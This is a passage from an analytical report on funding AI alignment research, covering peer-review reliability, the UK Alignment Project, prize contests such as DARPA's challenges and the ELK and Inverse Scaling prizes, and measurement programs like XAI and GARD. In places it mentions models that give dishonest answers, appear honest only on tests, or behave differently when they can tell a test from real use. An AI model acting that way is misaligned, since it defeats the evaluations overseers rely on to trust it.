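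Both analyses include only grants the NIH funded, which is a weakness. If a panel removed every poor proposal and the remaining ones were all about equally good, their scores would predict nothing, even though the panel had done its job perfectly. Lindner and Nakamura (2015), in *Examining the Predictive Validity of NIH Peer Review Scores*, add that the NIH negotiates with winners to fix problems the reviewers found, so the score describes the proposal as submitted, while the citations come from an improved version. Their argument is correct, though both worked at the NIH center that runs peer review and so had an interest in making it.

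Citations may also reflect a scientist's fame. A well-known scientist can attract high scores and many citations for the same mediocre idea, which could account for some of the panels' apparent skill at finding the very best grants. Citations, like patents, are also weak evidence that a safety method works. The NIH evidence is a guide to how well experts rank proposals in general, but it doesn't show whether they can recognize work that makes AI systems safer.

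### How far reviewers agree

Panels may predict poorly because their members judge the same proposal differently. Researchers measure agreement with the intraclass correlation, the share of the variation in scores that comes from differences between applications rather than from the reviewers or the circumstances of the review. A value of 1 means that scores depend only on the application. The usual standard for good reliability is 0.75.

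*Why do reviewers disagree?* (Hesselberg, Ulleberg and colleagues, 2026) analyzed 134,991 reviews of 28,573 applications to four Norwegian funders and found average correlations of 0.50 to 0.65. The figures for a single reviewer are lower, between 0.17 and 0.37 in an early study of the US National Science Foundation. *Heterogeneity of Inter-Rater Reliabilities of Grant Peer Reviews and Its Determinants* (Mutz, Bornmann and Daniel, 2012) reported 0.26 for the Austrian Science Fund, based on 23,414 ratings of 8,329 proposals.

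Adding reviewers helps, and a standard formula shows how much. If one reviewer has reliability *r*, the average of *k* reviewers has reliability

*kr* / (1 + (*k* − 1)*r*).

If a single reviewer's reliability is 0.26, as in the Austrian data, the average score of three reviewers has a reliability of about 0.51. Reaching 0.75 takes nine reviewers. Hesselberg and colleagues estimate that it takes between 6 and 15, depending on which published single-reviewer figure is used. At the Austrian level of agreement, a funder with 100 shortlisted proposals would need 900 reviews instead of 300. That would be hard in alignment research, where many of the qualified reviewers are likely to be applying for the same money.

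Better reviewers would not obviously solve the problem. In the Norwegian data, only 3% of the disagreement came from reviewers who consistently differed from their colleagues. Most of it was specific to the application or had no identifiable source. Reviewers chosen for their subject expertise disagreed slightly more than general panel members. Some disagreement may be useful, since reviewers who think alike will miss the same flaws. Hesselberg and colleagues expect clearer criteria and more structured review forms to help only a little.

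Agreement among reviewers also depends on which proposals a study includes. *An experimental study of simulated grant peer review* notes that several of the lowest published estimates came from a narrow band of applications, such as the top 18%, and that agreement is higher across the full range. Reviewers can agree that a proposal is weak and still disagree about which good one is best. However, *Peer Review Evaluation Process of Marie Curie Actions* reports very high agreement in a large set of applications to a European Union fellowship scheme, though this may be partly because the proposals were generally strong.

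### Novel ideas, and funding people instead of projects

A separate complaint is that panels are predictably too cautious. Boudreau and colleagues (2016), cited in Goldstein and Kearney's study of ARPA-E, found that reviewers systematically rated more novel proposals lower. They ran a real grant competition at a research university and randomly assigned reviewers to proposals, producing 2,130 reviewer-proposal pairs. Because the assignment was random, the result cannot come from novel proposals happening to get harsher reviewers.

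Reviewers may be right to rate novel proposals lower, since novel projects probably fail more often. The experiment measured what reviewers thought of the proposals, not how the research turned out. In Li and Agha's data, scores predicted high-impact papers somewhat better than they predicted ordinary citations, which would be unlikely if panels rejected every bold idea. But those data left out the novel proposals that panels turned down. Panels may therefore be good at ranking the ideas they consider respectable but bad at judging which ideas deserve consideration.

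In alignment research, a proposal to improve a popular interpretability method will go to reviewers who use that method, but a proposal from an economist or physicist with no such community behind it has to persuade reviewers who don't know its tools.

Funders can support scientists rather than specific projects, as the Howard Hughes Medical Institute, an American charity, does in biomedicine. It appoints scientists for renewable terms of several years, lets them change direction, and tolerates early failure. NIH project grants typically have shorter review cycles and aims fixed in advance. In 2011 Pierre Azoulay, Joshua Graff Zivin and Gustavo Manso compared scientists with Hughes appointments to NIH-funded scientists who had won prestigious early-career prizes. After their appointments, the Hughes scientists published roughly 40% more papers than the comparison group, and nearly twice as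 many that ranked in the top 1% by citations. They also moved into new topics more often, and published more papers that did poorly by the standard of their own earlier work. The increase in both successes and failures is consistent with scientists taking bigger risks.

Azoulay, Graff Zivin and Manso adjusted for each scientist's record, but the Hughes institute may have chosen scientists for promise that their records did not yet show, as ARPA-E's managers may have done with startups. An appointment also brings money and prestige as well as freedom, and the comparison cannot separate their effects.

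Long, flexible funding suits a field where models go out of date quickly, because researchers can switch to newer ones without renegotiating their grants. But choosing whom to fund is harder in alignment than in the mature field from which the Hughes institute selects. A forty-year-old scientist there has fifteen years of publications, while many alignment researchers have only a few. Established scientists who might enter from mathematics or economics have long records, but not in alignment. The Hughes result is therefore a good reason to fund some proven researchers this way, but it gives little support for funding newcomers without looking at their plans.

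### Why funders still use panels

Goldstein and Kearney trace American peer review of grants to an informal practice at the Office of Naval Research in the 1940s, where a manager who received a proposal outside their own competence would mail it to a colleague and then telephone for an opinion. Political pressure later moved decisions from staff to the reviewers. As this history suggests, the best argument for peer review is that a politician who favors a particular university, or an official who favors a particular company, has to convince outside experts who owe them nothing. This protection matters more in AI safety than in battery research because governments and companies both have a stake in which weaknesses AI safety researchers find.

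Peer review has a mixed record on fairness. Every applicant faces the same published criteria, and rejected applicants can at least point to them. But critics have documented biases by nationality, language, gender and prestige, as well as networks of insiders who favor each other. A program manager could have the same biases and, as the sole decision-maker, could not be outvoted.

An open competition also lets funders find people they have never heard of. Program managers search widely too, but they start with people they know and the people those contacts recommend. A small field whose researchers mostly know each other needs a way for outsiders to enter.

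Agencies have rarely tested alternatives to peer review, which weakens the argument its defenders sometimes make that nobody has devised a better system. Goldstein and Kearney observe that funders are reluctant to experiment with their own procedures and tend to change them based on intuition.

### Champions, lotteries and short applications

A funder can change how it uses reviewers' scores without changing the reviewers. In a hypothetical example, a funder can fund only one of four proposals, each scored by three reviewers from 1 (poor) to 7 (excellent).

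| Proposal | Scores | Average | Highest score | Average of 5 or more? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A: extend a popular interpretability method | 6, 6, 5 | 5.67 | 6 | Yes |
| B: apply an untried idea from economics | 7, 5, 3 | 5.00 | 7 | Yes |
| C: repeat a well-known safety experiment on new models | 5, 5, 5 | 5.00 | 5 | Yes |
| D: a vague plan to build a safe AI system | 4, 4, 3 | 3.67 | 4 | No |

Under the usual rule, the funder picks the proposal with the highest average score, which is A. Under a champion rule, the funder picks the proposal with the highest single score, which is B, because one reviewer thought it outstanding. Under a partial lottery, the funder draws at random from the proposals with an average of at least 5, so A, B and C each have a one-in-three chance. C can win only under the lottery, and D loses under all three rules.

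Under the usual rule, the result also depends on who happens to do the reviewing. If B's harshest reviewer had been busy and a replacement had given it a 6, B's average would have been 6.00, and it would have beaten A.

Champion rules try to counter the bias against novelty by funding a proposal that one reviewer strongly supports, even if the others don't. The closest thing to a test comes from ARPA-E, where managers favored proposals with a high top score. The projects that average scores would have ruled out had short-term results similar to those of the others. But the managers also read the proposals themselves. A mechanical rule would lack that check, and it would favor applicants with a friend on the panel. It would also be noisier than averaging, because one erratic score could win funding. A funder could reduce these problems by letting each reviewer champion only one proposal and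 requiring them to defend it in writing.

The finding that panels can barely rank good proposals supports the use of lotteries. Fang and colleagues suggest that reviewers identify the top 20% of proposals and that the agency then choose among them at random or according to its own priorities. They note that New Zealand's Health Research Council already used a lottery for its Explorer Grants. If scores within the top 20% predict almost nothing, choosing at random loses little quality on average and saves reviewers the time they now spend on fine distinctions. A lottery also gives the funder a fair comparison between winners and losers, which ARPA-E lacks.

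Random selection sacrifices some quality among the highest-scoring proposals, where scores did predict better results. Funding the few outstanding proposals directly and drawing lots among the next group would avoid that loss. A lottery also won't correct reviewers' conservatism if they remove the unusual proposals before the draw. A minister might find it hard to explain why a promising safety project was rejected at random, even if the alternative was to decide by a tenth of a point.

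Short first-stage applications save time. If one applicant in ten succeeds, the other nine have written unsuccessful full proposals, which reviewers have had to read. Asking for a brief outline first spares most of those nine from writing a full proposal. But the funder then makes most of its rejections on very little information, as happened at the largest public alignment fund.

### The Alignment Project

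The UK AI Security Institute opened the Alignment Project to applicants on July 30, 2025. Universities, nonprofits and companies from any country could apply. The UK AI Security Institute's *The Alignment Project Application Guidance* asked for an outline with at most 500 words on the problem and the proposed solution, 500 on deliverables and timing, and 200 on the budget. Applicants also listed their five most relevant pieces of earlier work. The institute judged the outlines on five criteria:

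- Relevance: a well-defined problem that fits the fund's research priorities.
- Feasibility: clear methods, and a realistic plan for the time and money.
- Innovation: something more than an incremental improvement on existing work.
- Actionability: tangible outputs, and a route to the companies, regulators or researchers who would use them.
- Team: the experience to do the work, with a reasonable budget.

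The AI Security Institute reported receiving more than 800 applications from 466 institutions in 42 countries, and it shortlisted 101. Each shortlisted team then worked for about four weeks with a research sponsor from the institute, who helped improve its plan, budget and explanation of how the research would reduce risk. Expert reviewers and a moderation board assessed the full proposals, and under the published rules the sponsors could not sit on the final panel. Each organization in the funding coalition could also score applications by its own criteria. The institute announced 60 winners in February 2026.

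| Stage | Applications left | Share of the previous stage | Share of all applications |
|---|---|---|---|
| Outlines | 800+ | | |
| Shortlist | 101 | at most 12.6% | at most 12.6% |
| Awards | 60 | 59.4% | at most 7.5% |

About 700 applicants were rejected on the basis of a 1,200-word outline, and only 41 after a full review. The NIH evidence suggests that reviewers can reject weak proposals fairly reliably, and many of the 700 may have been easy to reject. But the first cut left only an eighth of the field, which is well inside the range where panels ranked proposals poorly. The institute reserved its most careful review for applicants whose odds were already better than even. The guidance also allowed just one week between the deadline and the first decisions. Unusual ideas are the most likely to suffer when a reviewer has only a page or two to read and a few minutes to read it.

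An inexpensive way to test the first stage would have been to shortlist ten or twenty of the rejected outlines at random and score their full proposals. If they scored about as well as the others, the first stage was rejecting good ideas.

Newcomers to a field often have good technical ideas but struggle to connect them to the field's problems. Most panels ignore this difficulty. Giving shortlisted teams four weeks with a specialist before final scoring is a sensible response and can fix it. The help also gives the sponsor some influence over the content, so proposals may come to resemble what the institute's own researchers believe. Keeping sponsors off the final panel reduces the conflict of interest but doesn't remove this influence on the proposals.

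The fund sought researchers new to AI safety. The UK AI Security Institute's *Our priority research areas* explains that the fund arranged its research questions by academic discipline so that a mathematician or an economist could go straight to the relevant part. The fund also chose areas that it thought the AI safety community underrated. A panel made up only of AI safety researchers might have passed over two of the winning projects. In one, the economists Dirk Bergemann and Stephen Morris are applying the theory of incentives and information to AI systems. One of their questions is what changes when designers can decide what a system remembers and forgets, which is impossible with human employees. In the other, Eva Silverstein and Surya Ganguli at Stanford are testing a training method whose behavior follows a known probability distribution, which might make it easier to predict what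 kind of model a training run will produce.

Applicants came from 42 countries, and the winning projects came from 8, by the UK government's count. Without the number of applications from each country, people outside the fund cannot tell whether the narrower spread reflects the quality of the proposals or a preference for familiar institutions.

Official accounts differ on whether £27 million was the amount available or the amount awarded. When the winners were announced, the institute and the government both gave it as the total funding available. It is the sum of the original £15 million and £12 million in new pledges. The institute's later project page gives it as the amount awarded in the first round. Both could be true if the fund spent everything at once, in which case the average award across the 60 projects would be about £450,000, within the range of £50,000 to £1 million that the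 institute reports. But some of the total may be computing time, since DIGIT, a technology news site, reported at the launch that the support included up to £5 million in cloud credits. Because £27 million matches the pledges exactly, it is safest to treat it as the size of the fund and the most that the projects can have received.

The sum is large for the field. Open Philanthropy, the biggest charitable funder in the area, had paid for only about $12 million of technical alignment and oversight projects in the previous year, according to Transformer's *UK launches £15 million AI alignment project*. (Open Philanthropy is also Transformer's main funder.)

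The institute and the government had both promised a second round for the summer of 2026. The institute has since written that it is unlikely to run a similar program in 2026, though it expects to offer other academic grants. A researcher who missed the first round and spent months preparing for the second has lost that time. A fund that wants to draw researchers from other fields needs a predictable calendar, because a professor will not hire a student for a grant call that may not reopen.

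Less than a year has passed since the announcement, which is too little time to judge the winners' exploratory research by its publications. The institute pays the grants monthly in arrears, after teams report against milestones, and pays in advance only in exceptional cases. This protects taxpayers, but it is close to the opposite of the Hughes approach and favors institutions that can cover salaries while they wait.

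### Speed and size in comparable programs

Open Philanthropy, since renamed Coefficient Giving, ran the most similar private competition, *A Call for AI Safety Research* (2025), which offered about $40 million over five months. The UK AI Security Institute has also run a smaller Challenge Fund for AI security and safety research (*Grants*).

| | Alignment Project | Open Philanthropy's 2025 call | Challenge Fund |
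|---|---|---|---|
| Typical grant | £50,000 to £1 million | $50,000 to $5 million | £50,000 to £200,000 |
| First application | Outline of up to 1,200 words | 300 words | Short outline |
| Planned first reply | 1 week after the deadline | Within 2 weeks | 2 to 4 weeks |
| Planned final decision | 8 to 10 weeks after the deadline | About 2 months after applying | About 8 to 10 weeks after applying |

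All three aimed to decide in about two months. The Alignment Project announced its winners 23 weeks after its deadline, though it may have told them earlier. That is still short compared with the two years that can pass between an ARPA-E manager choosing a problem and research beginning.

The biggest difference is that Open Philanthropy's own staff evaluated the applications. A written plan and a short video call could be enough for a small grant, while larger requests led to longer discussions of the evaluators' main concerns. Open Philanthropy also replied to applications as they arrived rather than after a single deadline. This process resembles a program manager's discretion more than a panel's vote, and it shares the weakness of favoring topics the evaluators already know, which Open Philanthropy acknowledged about its 21 research areas. It set a high bar for entirely new approaches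 to aligning superintelligent systems, while the Alignment Project looked for neglected areas.

Its call allowed more uses of the money. Besides single projects of six months to two years, it would fund a new professor's laboratory, general support for an existing research organization, or the founding of a new one. Such grants depend partly on confidence in the people receiving them, so a public fund that pays only for milestones cannot easily make them.

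Schmidt Sciences, another philanthropic funder, offered two tiers of grants in its call on the science of trustworthy AI, one of up to $1 million and one of $1 million to $5 million or more, both lasting one to three years. It said it was most interested in ambitious proposals for the larger tier. Large grants let a team hire engineers and run serious experiments, but they also depend more on picking the best of several good proposals, which panels do badly. A budget of $40 million pays for 8 projects at $5 million each or 80 at $500,000. A funder that cannot tell which of its good proposals is the best has a reason to fund more of them with smaller grants, at least until early results show which ones deserve more money.

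## Evidence on prizes and challenges

A funder that cannot tell which of several good proposals is best can avoid the choice by offering a prize. But it then has to define success precisely enough to judge entries, which is hard in alignment research. The cost of entering also keeps some good teams away.

### Who can afford to enter

Suppose a government offers a $2 million prize for software that detects one kind of hidden fault in AI models. A team of four would need a year and $500,000 to build it, including $150,000 for computing, and estimates its chance of winning at 15%. Its expected winnings are 15% of $2 million, or $300,000. It would lose $200,000 on average, so it should stay out unless the funder helps.

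| Help from the funder | Cost to the team | Expected winnings | Average gain or loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | $500,000 | $300,000 | −$200,000 |
| $150,000 in computing credits | $350,000 | $300,000 | −$50,000 |
| The same credits and $100,000 in cash | $250,000 | $300,000 | +$50,000 |

With a 30% chance of winning and no upfront funding, the team would come out $100,000 ahead on average but would still have a 70% chance of losing $500,000. A large company can absorb that loss, but a startup or university group usually can't. Prizes without upfront funding therefore favor entrants that already have money.

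Upfront help shifts some of the cost of failure back to the funder. If ten teams each receive $250,000 in cash and credits, the funder has spent $2.5 million, more than the prize, before seeing a result.

Many teams enter even when the prize cannot cover their costs. In 2004 the X-Prize Foundation paid $10 million for a private suborbital spaceflight. Brunt, Lerner and Nicholas (2011), in *Inducement Prizes and Innovation*, note that the 26 competing teams spent more than $100 million in total. The prize could cover at most $10 million of this. Something else must explain the rest, such as publicity, future business or overconfidence.

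### Medals and money

Brunt and colleagues studied the farm machinery contests that the Royal Agricultural Society of England ran from 1839 to 1939. The contests drew 15,032 entries, and the society made 1,986 awards. It announced the prizes a year ahead and tested the machines under working conditions. In 1877 the judges withheld a gold medal for sheaf-binding machines because none worked well enough, and a year later they gave it to an improved model.

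From 1856 to 1872, the society rotated its prizes among three groups of machinery on a fixed schedule, so their timing did not depend on which fields were already advancing quickly. In those years, doubling the prize money in a field was associated with less than 1% more patents. An extra medal of any kind was associated with 8% more patents, and an extra gold medal with 12% to 16% more. A gold medal was also associated with 23% more patents that inventors later paid £50 to keep in force, a rough sign of value.

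The number of cash prizes also mattered more than their size. Over the whole century, doubling the number was associated with 23% more entries, while raising the average value was associated with no increase. The prize money was only about a third of the sale price of a single machine. Inventors seem to have wanted the society's approval, which they could advertise to farmers.

These estimates are less certain than they look. The society announced only 16 gold medals in the period, often alongside cash, and some of the medal effects weaken after adjusting for it. Over the whole century, the prizes had no detectable effect on patents. Some inventors may also have delayed a patent to match the prize schedule. But Brunt and colleagues found no sign that inventors abandoned other fields to pursue prizes. Patents also rose among inventors who never entered, perhaps because they learned from the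 announcements which problems mattered.

The Royal Society of Arts, another British body, had less success. *Prestige and Profit*, a study of several thousand of its awards, finds that inventors with commercially valuable ideas usually took out patents and ignored the prizes. The Royal Society of Arts at first refused to reward patented inventions, so inventors had to choose between a patent and a prize, whereas the agricultural society let them have both. Khan's *Inventing Prizes*, which surveys Britain, France and the United States, concludes that reward systems run by administrators had several flaws in design and practice. A government that makes winners give their work away may likewise attract mostly work that nobody would buy. This matters less in alignment, where much of the useful research has no buyer.

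*The Effects of Prize Structures on Innovative Performance* (Graff Zivin and Lyons, 2021) reports a randomized experiment on how to divide prize money. A large life sciences company ran a contest and randomly assigned entrants to one of two schemes. One gave all the money to the winner, while the other divided the same total among the ten best entries in declining amounts. The winner-takes-all scheme produced significantly more novel work and did not reduce output on average. Because everyone was competing for a prize, the experiment doesn't show whether prizes work better than grants. More novel entries also aren't necessarily better.

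### The Grand Challenges

In 2004 DARPA offered $1 million for the fastest driverless vehicle to cover 142 miles of the Mojave Desert in under ten hours. Fifteen vehicles started, and the best one traveled about 7 miles. Nobody won, and DARPA announced a second race with a $2 million prize.

DARPA (2006) described its second driverless-vehicle race in a report to Congress. The agency discussed draft rules with possible entrants, then received 195 applications for a course with room for about 25 vehicles. Staff scored videos from 136 teams and visited 118 of them, watching each vehicle drive a 200-meter test course three times. They invited 43 teams to an eight-day qualifying event and 23 to the race. Scores at each stage correlated with performance in the race. Grant panels predict results much less well, but they have to judge plans rather than working machines.

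Teams could not charge their expenses to government contracts, so they had to find sponsors. DARPA closed the area to them ten weeks before the race and revealed the exact route two hours before the start, which prevented them from rehearsing it.

Five vehicles completed the 132-mile course in October 2005, four of them within ten hours. Stanford University's team won in 6 hours 53 minutes, about 11 minutes ahead of the next vehicle. All but one of the 23 finalists got farther than the best vehicle had in 2004.

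DARPA spent $7.8 million on running the event, nearly four times the prize, so a funder that budgets only for the prize will run short. The teams' own spending was additional, and much of it went into vehicles that didn't finish.

Progress over the 19 months was remarkable, but nobody knows how much of it would have happened without the prize. Thirty-five of the teams had applied before, and sensors and computers were improving anyway. DARPA reported to Congress only five months after the race, and its authority to award prizes was due to expire the next year. The report did include some early signs of use. The truck maker Oshkosh, whose vehicle finished fifth, had demonstrated a driverless version of an army supply truck in January 2006. DARPA's program managers were also receiving proposals from people who had never worked with the agency.

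The race was easy to judge because a vehicle either reached the finish or didn't. But it tested driving on a closed desert course. DARPA acknowledged that driving safely around people and in towns remained unsolved, and it held an Urban Challenge in 2007. DARPA (2014) expected its computer security contest, the Cyber Grand Challenge, to stimulate research and commercial investment as the desert races had.

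### The AI Cyber Challenge

From 2023 to 2025, DARPA ran the AI Cyber Challenge with its health counterpart, ARPA-H, to develop AI systems that could find and repair security flaws in open-source software without human help. Although the challenge addressed security rather than alignment, it is a useful precedent because the entrants relied on frontier models and the organizers had to judge work done by AI. DARPA's *AIxCC* puts the total prize money at $29.5 million.

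| Stage | Recipients | Prize money |
|---|---|---|
| Small-business track, March 2024 | Seven companies, $1 million each | $7 million |
| Semifinal, August 2024 | Seven finalists, $2 million each | $14 million |
| Final, August 2025 | $4 million, $3 million and $1.5 million for the top three | $8.5 million |

DARPA therefore committed 71% of the money before the final. The first $7 million went to small companies to develop their systems (DARPA, 2024). Anyone else could register through an open track with a five-page technical plan. Four of the seven funded companies listed on the AIxCC website reached the final, including Trail of Bits, which came second. The winner, Team Atlanta, which drew on Georgia Tech, Samsung Research and two Korean universities, was not on that list. A contest open only to the funded companies would have excluded it. Upfront money may have kept some good small teams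 in the contest, or DARPA may have picked companies that would have done well anyway.

In the final, seven systems ran by themselves for about 143 hours, each with $85,000 of cloud computing and $50,000 of AI model credits. The organizers had planted 63 flaws in real software. Zhang, Park and colleagues (2026) explain in *SoK* that the points reflected how much of a software developer's time each output would save or waste. A correct repair earned 3 to 6 points, while proof that a flaw existed earned 1 or 2. Linking the findings about one flaw could add 7 points if done correctly or subtract 7 if not. Late answers earned less. A team with 90% accuracy on a task lost almost none of its points for that task, while one with 40% accuracy lost 13%.

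The accuracy penalty moved Theori from ahead of Trail of Bits to behind it, which cost Theori $1.5 million in prize money. DARPA's emphasis on repairs remains sound, since AI systems now produce more bug reports than volunteers can check. In a recent pilot, GitHub and Microsoft had to reduce thousands of raw AI findings to 99 checked reports for six projects (Wolf and Cochran 2026, *Maintainers don't need more AI bug reports. They need fixes*).

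The organizers revised their rules during the competition. DARPA (2023) published a draft scoring system for comment. At the semifinal, a repair counted only if the same team had proved that the flaw existed, which penalized systems that were good at repair but poor at discovery. The organizers dropped that condition for the final and held three unscored practice rounds so that both they and the teams could find problems early.

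DARPA's *AI Cyber Challenge marks pivotal inflection point for cyber defense* (2025) reports that the finalists found 54 of the 63 planted flaws (86%) and repaired 43 (68%), up from 37% and 25% at the semifinal. The whole gain can't be attributed to the contest, because the tasks were different and AI models had improved in the meantime. Zhang and colleagues later counted 25 real flaws that the systems had discovered, 12 of which the systems had repaired. DARPA put the average cost of a successful task at about $152 and compared that favorably with the bounties companies pay to human researchers. But the figure covers only computing and model use during the final, not the two years of engineering or the prizes.

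The final scores are a poor guide to which research ideas were best. Team Atlanta scored 393 points and Trail of Bits 219, but Zhang and colleagues attribute most of the score differences to stability. Several systems crashed or stalled partway through. One standard technique would have found about half of the planted flaws, and a system that applied standard techniques reliably could have finished in the top three. The organizers' records were also too sparse to distinguish a bad method from a crash.

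DARPA (2024) announced at the semifinal that teams had to release their systems as open-source software to accept prizes, and all seven finalists did. Six months later, hardly anyone else could use them. Chin, Kim and colleagues (2026) found in *OSS-CRS* that the systems were built for a cloud setup that the organizers had since shut down, and that the winning system alone needed more than 20 cloud machines. They adapted that system to run on ordinary computers, and it found ten previously unknown flaws, three of them serious, in eight projects. The leader of Team Atlanta co-wrote both this study and Zhang's, so neither is independent, though both openly report the contest's weaknesses.

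DARPA and ARPA-H added $1.4 million, about 5% of the main prize money, for putting the technology into real software. It would have helped more if the judges had required each finalist's system to run on a computer that its team had never touched.

### Contests in AI safety

Prizes for AI safety itself have been much smaller, and private organizations have run the best-known ones. In early 2022 the Alignment Research Center, a nonprofit, offered prizes for ways to elicit latent knowledge, which means training a model to accurately report information it has but people can't check. It received 197 proposals and awarded 32 prizes of $5,000 to $20,000 and 24 honorable mentions of $1,000. The total, $274,000, was less than the average grant in Britain's Alignment Project.

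Entrants did not have to build anything, because the problem was still theoretical. The judges looked for counterexamples, cases in which a model trained by the proposed method would still give dishonest answers. Judges can assess theoretical work this way, but the assessment depends on their ingenuity. A method may be unsafe even if they find no counterexample.

The contest also had practical problems. In the discussion under *Prizes for ELK proposals*, a possible entrant worried about investing time only for the organizers to close the contest before they could submit. Credit was also hard to assign because entrants were building on each other's public comments. In the discussion of *ELK first round contest winners*, one winner estimated that they would have been half as likely to have their idea without an earlier comment by Scott Viteri. On that estimate, half of the idea's value depended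 on both people. Splitting that half equally, as the Shapley value does, gave Viteri 25%, the share of the prize the winner suggested transferring. Most entrants won't be so generous, and a larger prize would give them more reason to keep ideas to themselves.

The center later shifted its own work to the mathematical problem of how to reason when quantities are presumed to be independent, which makes it hard to tell how much the winning proposals contributed to later research.

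The Inverse Scaling Prize, which is better documented, asked for tasks on which larger language models do worse. Models usually improve as they get larger, so these exceptions might warn of future failures. Entrants submitted test questions, an argument for why the task mattered, and results from several sizes of GPT-3. According to *Inverse Scaling* (2023), the organizers offered up to ten prizes of $5,000, five of $20,000 and one of $100,000. They held two rounds so that first-round entrants could use the reviewers' comments and try again.

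*Inverse scaling can become U-shaped* (2022) tested eleven of the contest's tasks on larger models and found that on six of them, performance fell as models grew, then recovered. Adding one worked example to the prompt removed the steady decline on all eleven. The entrants had followed the rules, and the failures were real on the models they could test, but many did not persist. The contest was still productive because it gave other researchers ready-made tests, and they published results from them before the organizers published their paper.

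The 2025 ARC Prize, a contest about AI capability (no relation to the Alignment Research Center), ranked entries by score and gave separate awards for papers, another design that a safety prize could copy. *ARC Prize 2025* (2026) describes the contest's puzzles, which each follow a different rule that the solver has to discover. The winning paper described a tiny model that reached only about 8% on this benchmark. A contest based on scores alone would have passed over that idea, since the ARC Prize website lists a scored entry that reached 15.42%.

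### When entrants optimize the score

The main objection to prizes is that entrants will pursue whatever earns points, whether or not it is useful. DARPA's Cyber Grand Challenge, which ended in 2016, is an example. *Quantifiable & Comparable Evaluations of Cyber Defensive Capabilities* (2019) cites a competitor's claim that, in a simulation, an entry that took no action would have placed third.

A scoring rule can also reward bad work when nobody is trying to game it. Zhang and colleagues gave two AI repair tools the planted flaws from the AI Cyber Challenge, then had experts inspect the repairs that passed every automatic check. The experts rejected 38% of one tool's repairs and 46% of the other's. Some had stopped a crash without removing its cause, and others had changed what the software did. Even Team Atlanta and Trail of Bits got 16% and 21% of their repairs wrong, respectively.

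Organizers can hide the test to stop entrants from preparing for particular questions. DARPA concealed the desert route, and the AI Cyber Challenge used mostly new flaws so that the answers could not have been in AI models' training data. Secrecy can't correct a bad measure, though, because a faulty repair that passes an automatic check will pass it whether or not the check is secret.

Expert judges can catch some of what automatic checks miss. Reviewing each tool's 50 to 60 repairs took about one person-week, which a contest with $29.5 million in prizes could easily afford. Judges can also reward good work that the rules didn't anticipate. The agricultural society announced 205 silver medals and awarded 498, many of them for inventions it had not asked for. But judges would disagree with each other, as grant reviewers do, which would make their decisions unreliable, and entrants might tailor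 their work to the judges' tastes.

Running a contest in stages lets organizers correct a bad rule before it decides the final winners, as DARPA did after its 2024 semifinal. This works only if they notice the mistake between stages. Organizers can easily see that a vehicle is stuck in the sand, but a safety method that only taught a model to appear honest could pass the first stage and give them no reason to change the test.

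## Defining success when it is hard to measure

ARPA-E's grid-storage program, GRIDS, set a target of $100 per kilowatt-hour, which was low enough to transform the electricity industry. Battery makers were still measuring themselves against that target years later. Azoulay and colleagues cite a trade magazine's 2017 report that one battery maker, Eos, had brought its systems below $100.

Cost per kilowatt-hour means the same thing for every kind of battery, so a program manager can compare teams that use different chemistries. Buyers care about it, and engineers can divide it among a battery's parts and set a milestone for each. The measure still has gaps. GRIDS asked applicants for a projected cost, and it is easier to project a low cost than to build a battery that achieves it. A low price is also worth little if the battery soon wears out. But engineers can see these gaps and address them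 with other targets, such as a minimum lifetime.

Alignment has no agreed unit of measurement. Suppose one model gives misleading answers in 2% of conversations, while another is honest in conversation but sabotages one software project in a million. Researchers have no agreed way to weigh these failures against each other, and any weighting would depend on who uses the models and for what. A model's failures can also become more dangerous without becoming more frequent if people start trusting it with more important work.

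### Output, test results and safety in use

A program can measure what its researchers produce, how models behave on tests, or how safely models behave once people use them. Progress reports easily mix these up.

| Measure | Examples | How it can mislead |
|---|---|---|
| Research output | Papers, patents, released tools | Good research may make no model safer |
| Behavior on tests | Share of hidden flaws found, rate of cheating on coding tasks | Models may behave differently outside the test |
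| Safety in use | Accidents, harmful actions that monitors catch | Rare failures may appear too late, and weak monitoring looks like safety |

Public programs ultimately fund research to make AI safe in use, but researchers can rarely measure that safety within the life of a grant, partly because ruling out rare failures takes so many trials. If a model fails in none of *n* independent trials, its true failure rate could still be as high as about 3/*n*, at the usual 95% confidence level. After 10,000 trials without a failure, the model could therefore still fail about once in every 3,300 uses, or about 300 times a day at a million uses a day. The calculation also assumes that the trials resemble real use, which is doubtful if the model can tell the two apart.

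A program will mostly have to judge its projects on tests, so its designers need to choose tests that a team is unlikely to pass without making progress.

### Explainable AI and GARD

Three American programs have already had to define success for reliable AI. All of them began before ChatGPT, so their results don't show what today's methods can do, but the problems they had with measurement are more relevant today.

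DARPA's Explainable AI program ran from 2017 to 2021 (Gunning, Vorm and colleagues, 2021). It aimed to create AI systems that users can understand and "appropriately" trust, according to Gunning and Aha's *DARPA's Explainable Artificial Intelligence Program*. A 2017 program update, Gunning's *Explainable Artificial Intelligence (XAI)*, lists questions that a user should be able to answer about a system, including when it fails, when to trust it and how to correct an error.

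A program that wants users to trust an AI system "appropriately" has to count how often they accept wrong answers or reject right ones. Suppose the system is right in 80 of 100 cases. One group of users reads persuasive explanations and accepts all 100 answers. Another group reads plainer explanations, accepts 75 of the 80 right answers and rejects 15 of the 20 wrong ones. The first group would report more trust in a survey, but it made 20 mistakes, compared with 10 in the second group. The program can count these mistakes only in cases where someone already knows the right answer.

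Even that better measure covers only whether an explanation helped the user, and an explanation could help without describing what the system computed. Alignment researchers need accurate descriptions because one of their worries is a model whose stated reasons differ from its real ones. Five years after Explainable AI ended, DARPA still calls it an open challenge to let operators accurately predict, explain and audit a model's behavior. The program evidently didn't settle the matter, though AI systems have changed too much since then for this to prove that it failed.

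DARPA's Guaranteeing AI Robustness Against Deception program, or GARD, dealt with inputs designed to fool a model. When it announced the program in 2019, DARPA gave the example of an altered stop sign that a vision system read as a 45-mile-per-hour speed limit. Defenses at the time protected against specific attacks known in advance. In its call for proposals, *Guaranteeing AI Robustness Against Deception (GARD)*, DARPA asked for theory, algorithms and evaluation frameworks that would significantly improve robustness.

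Robustness depends on the attacks used, so a defense that stops every attack on a list may still fail against a new one. GARD teams therefore built a testbed called Armory, in which researchers could change the scenario and rerun a defense against a range of attacks, as DARPA described in 2021. This made results repeatable, but Armory could not test defenses against attacks that nobody had thought of.

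In March 2024, DARPA handed GARD's defensive tools to the Pentagon's Chief Digital and Artificial Intelligence Office, according to DefenseScoop's *DARPA transitions new technology to shield military AI systems from trickery* (2024). A handover to a customer is a better outcome than an unread paper, but it is still a measure of output and doesn't show how much harder military AI systems have become to fool.

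### TrojAI's hidden models

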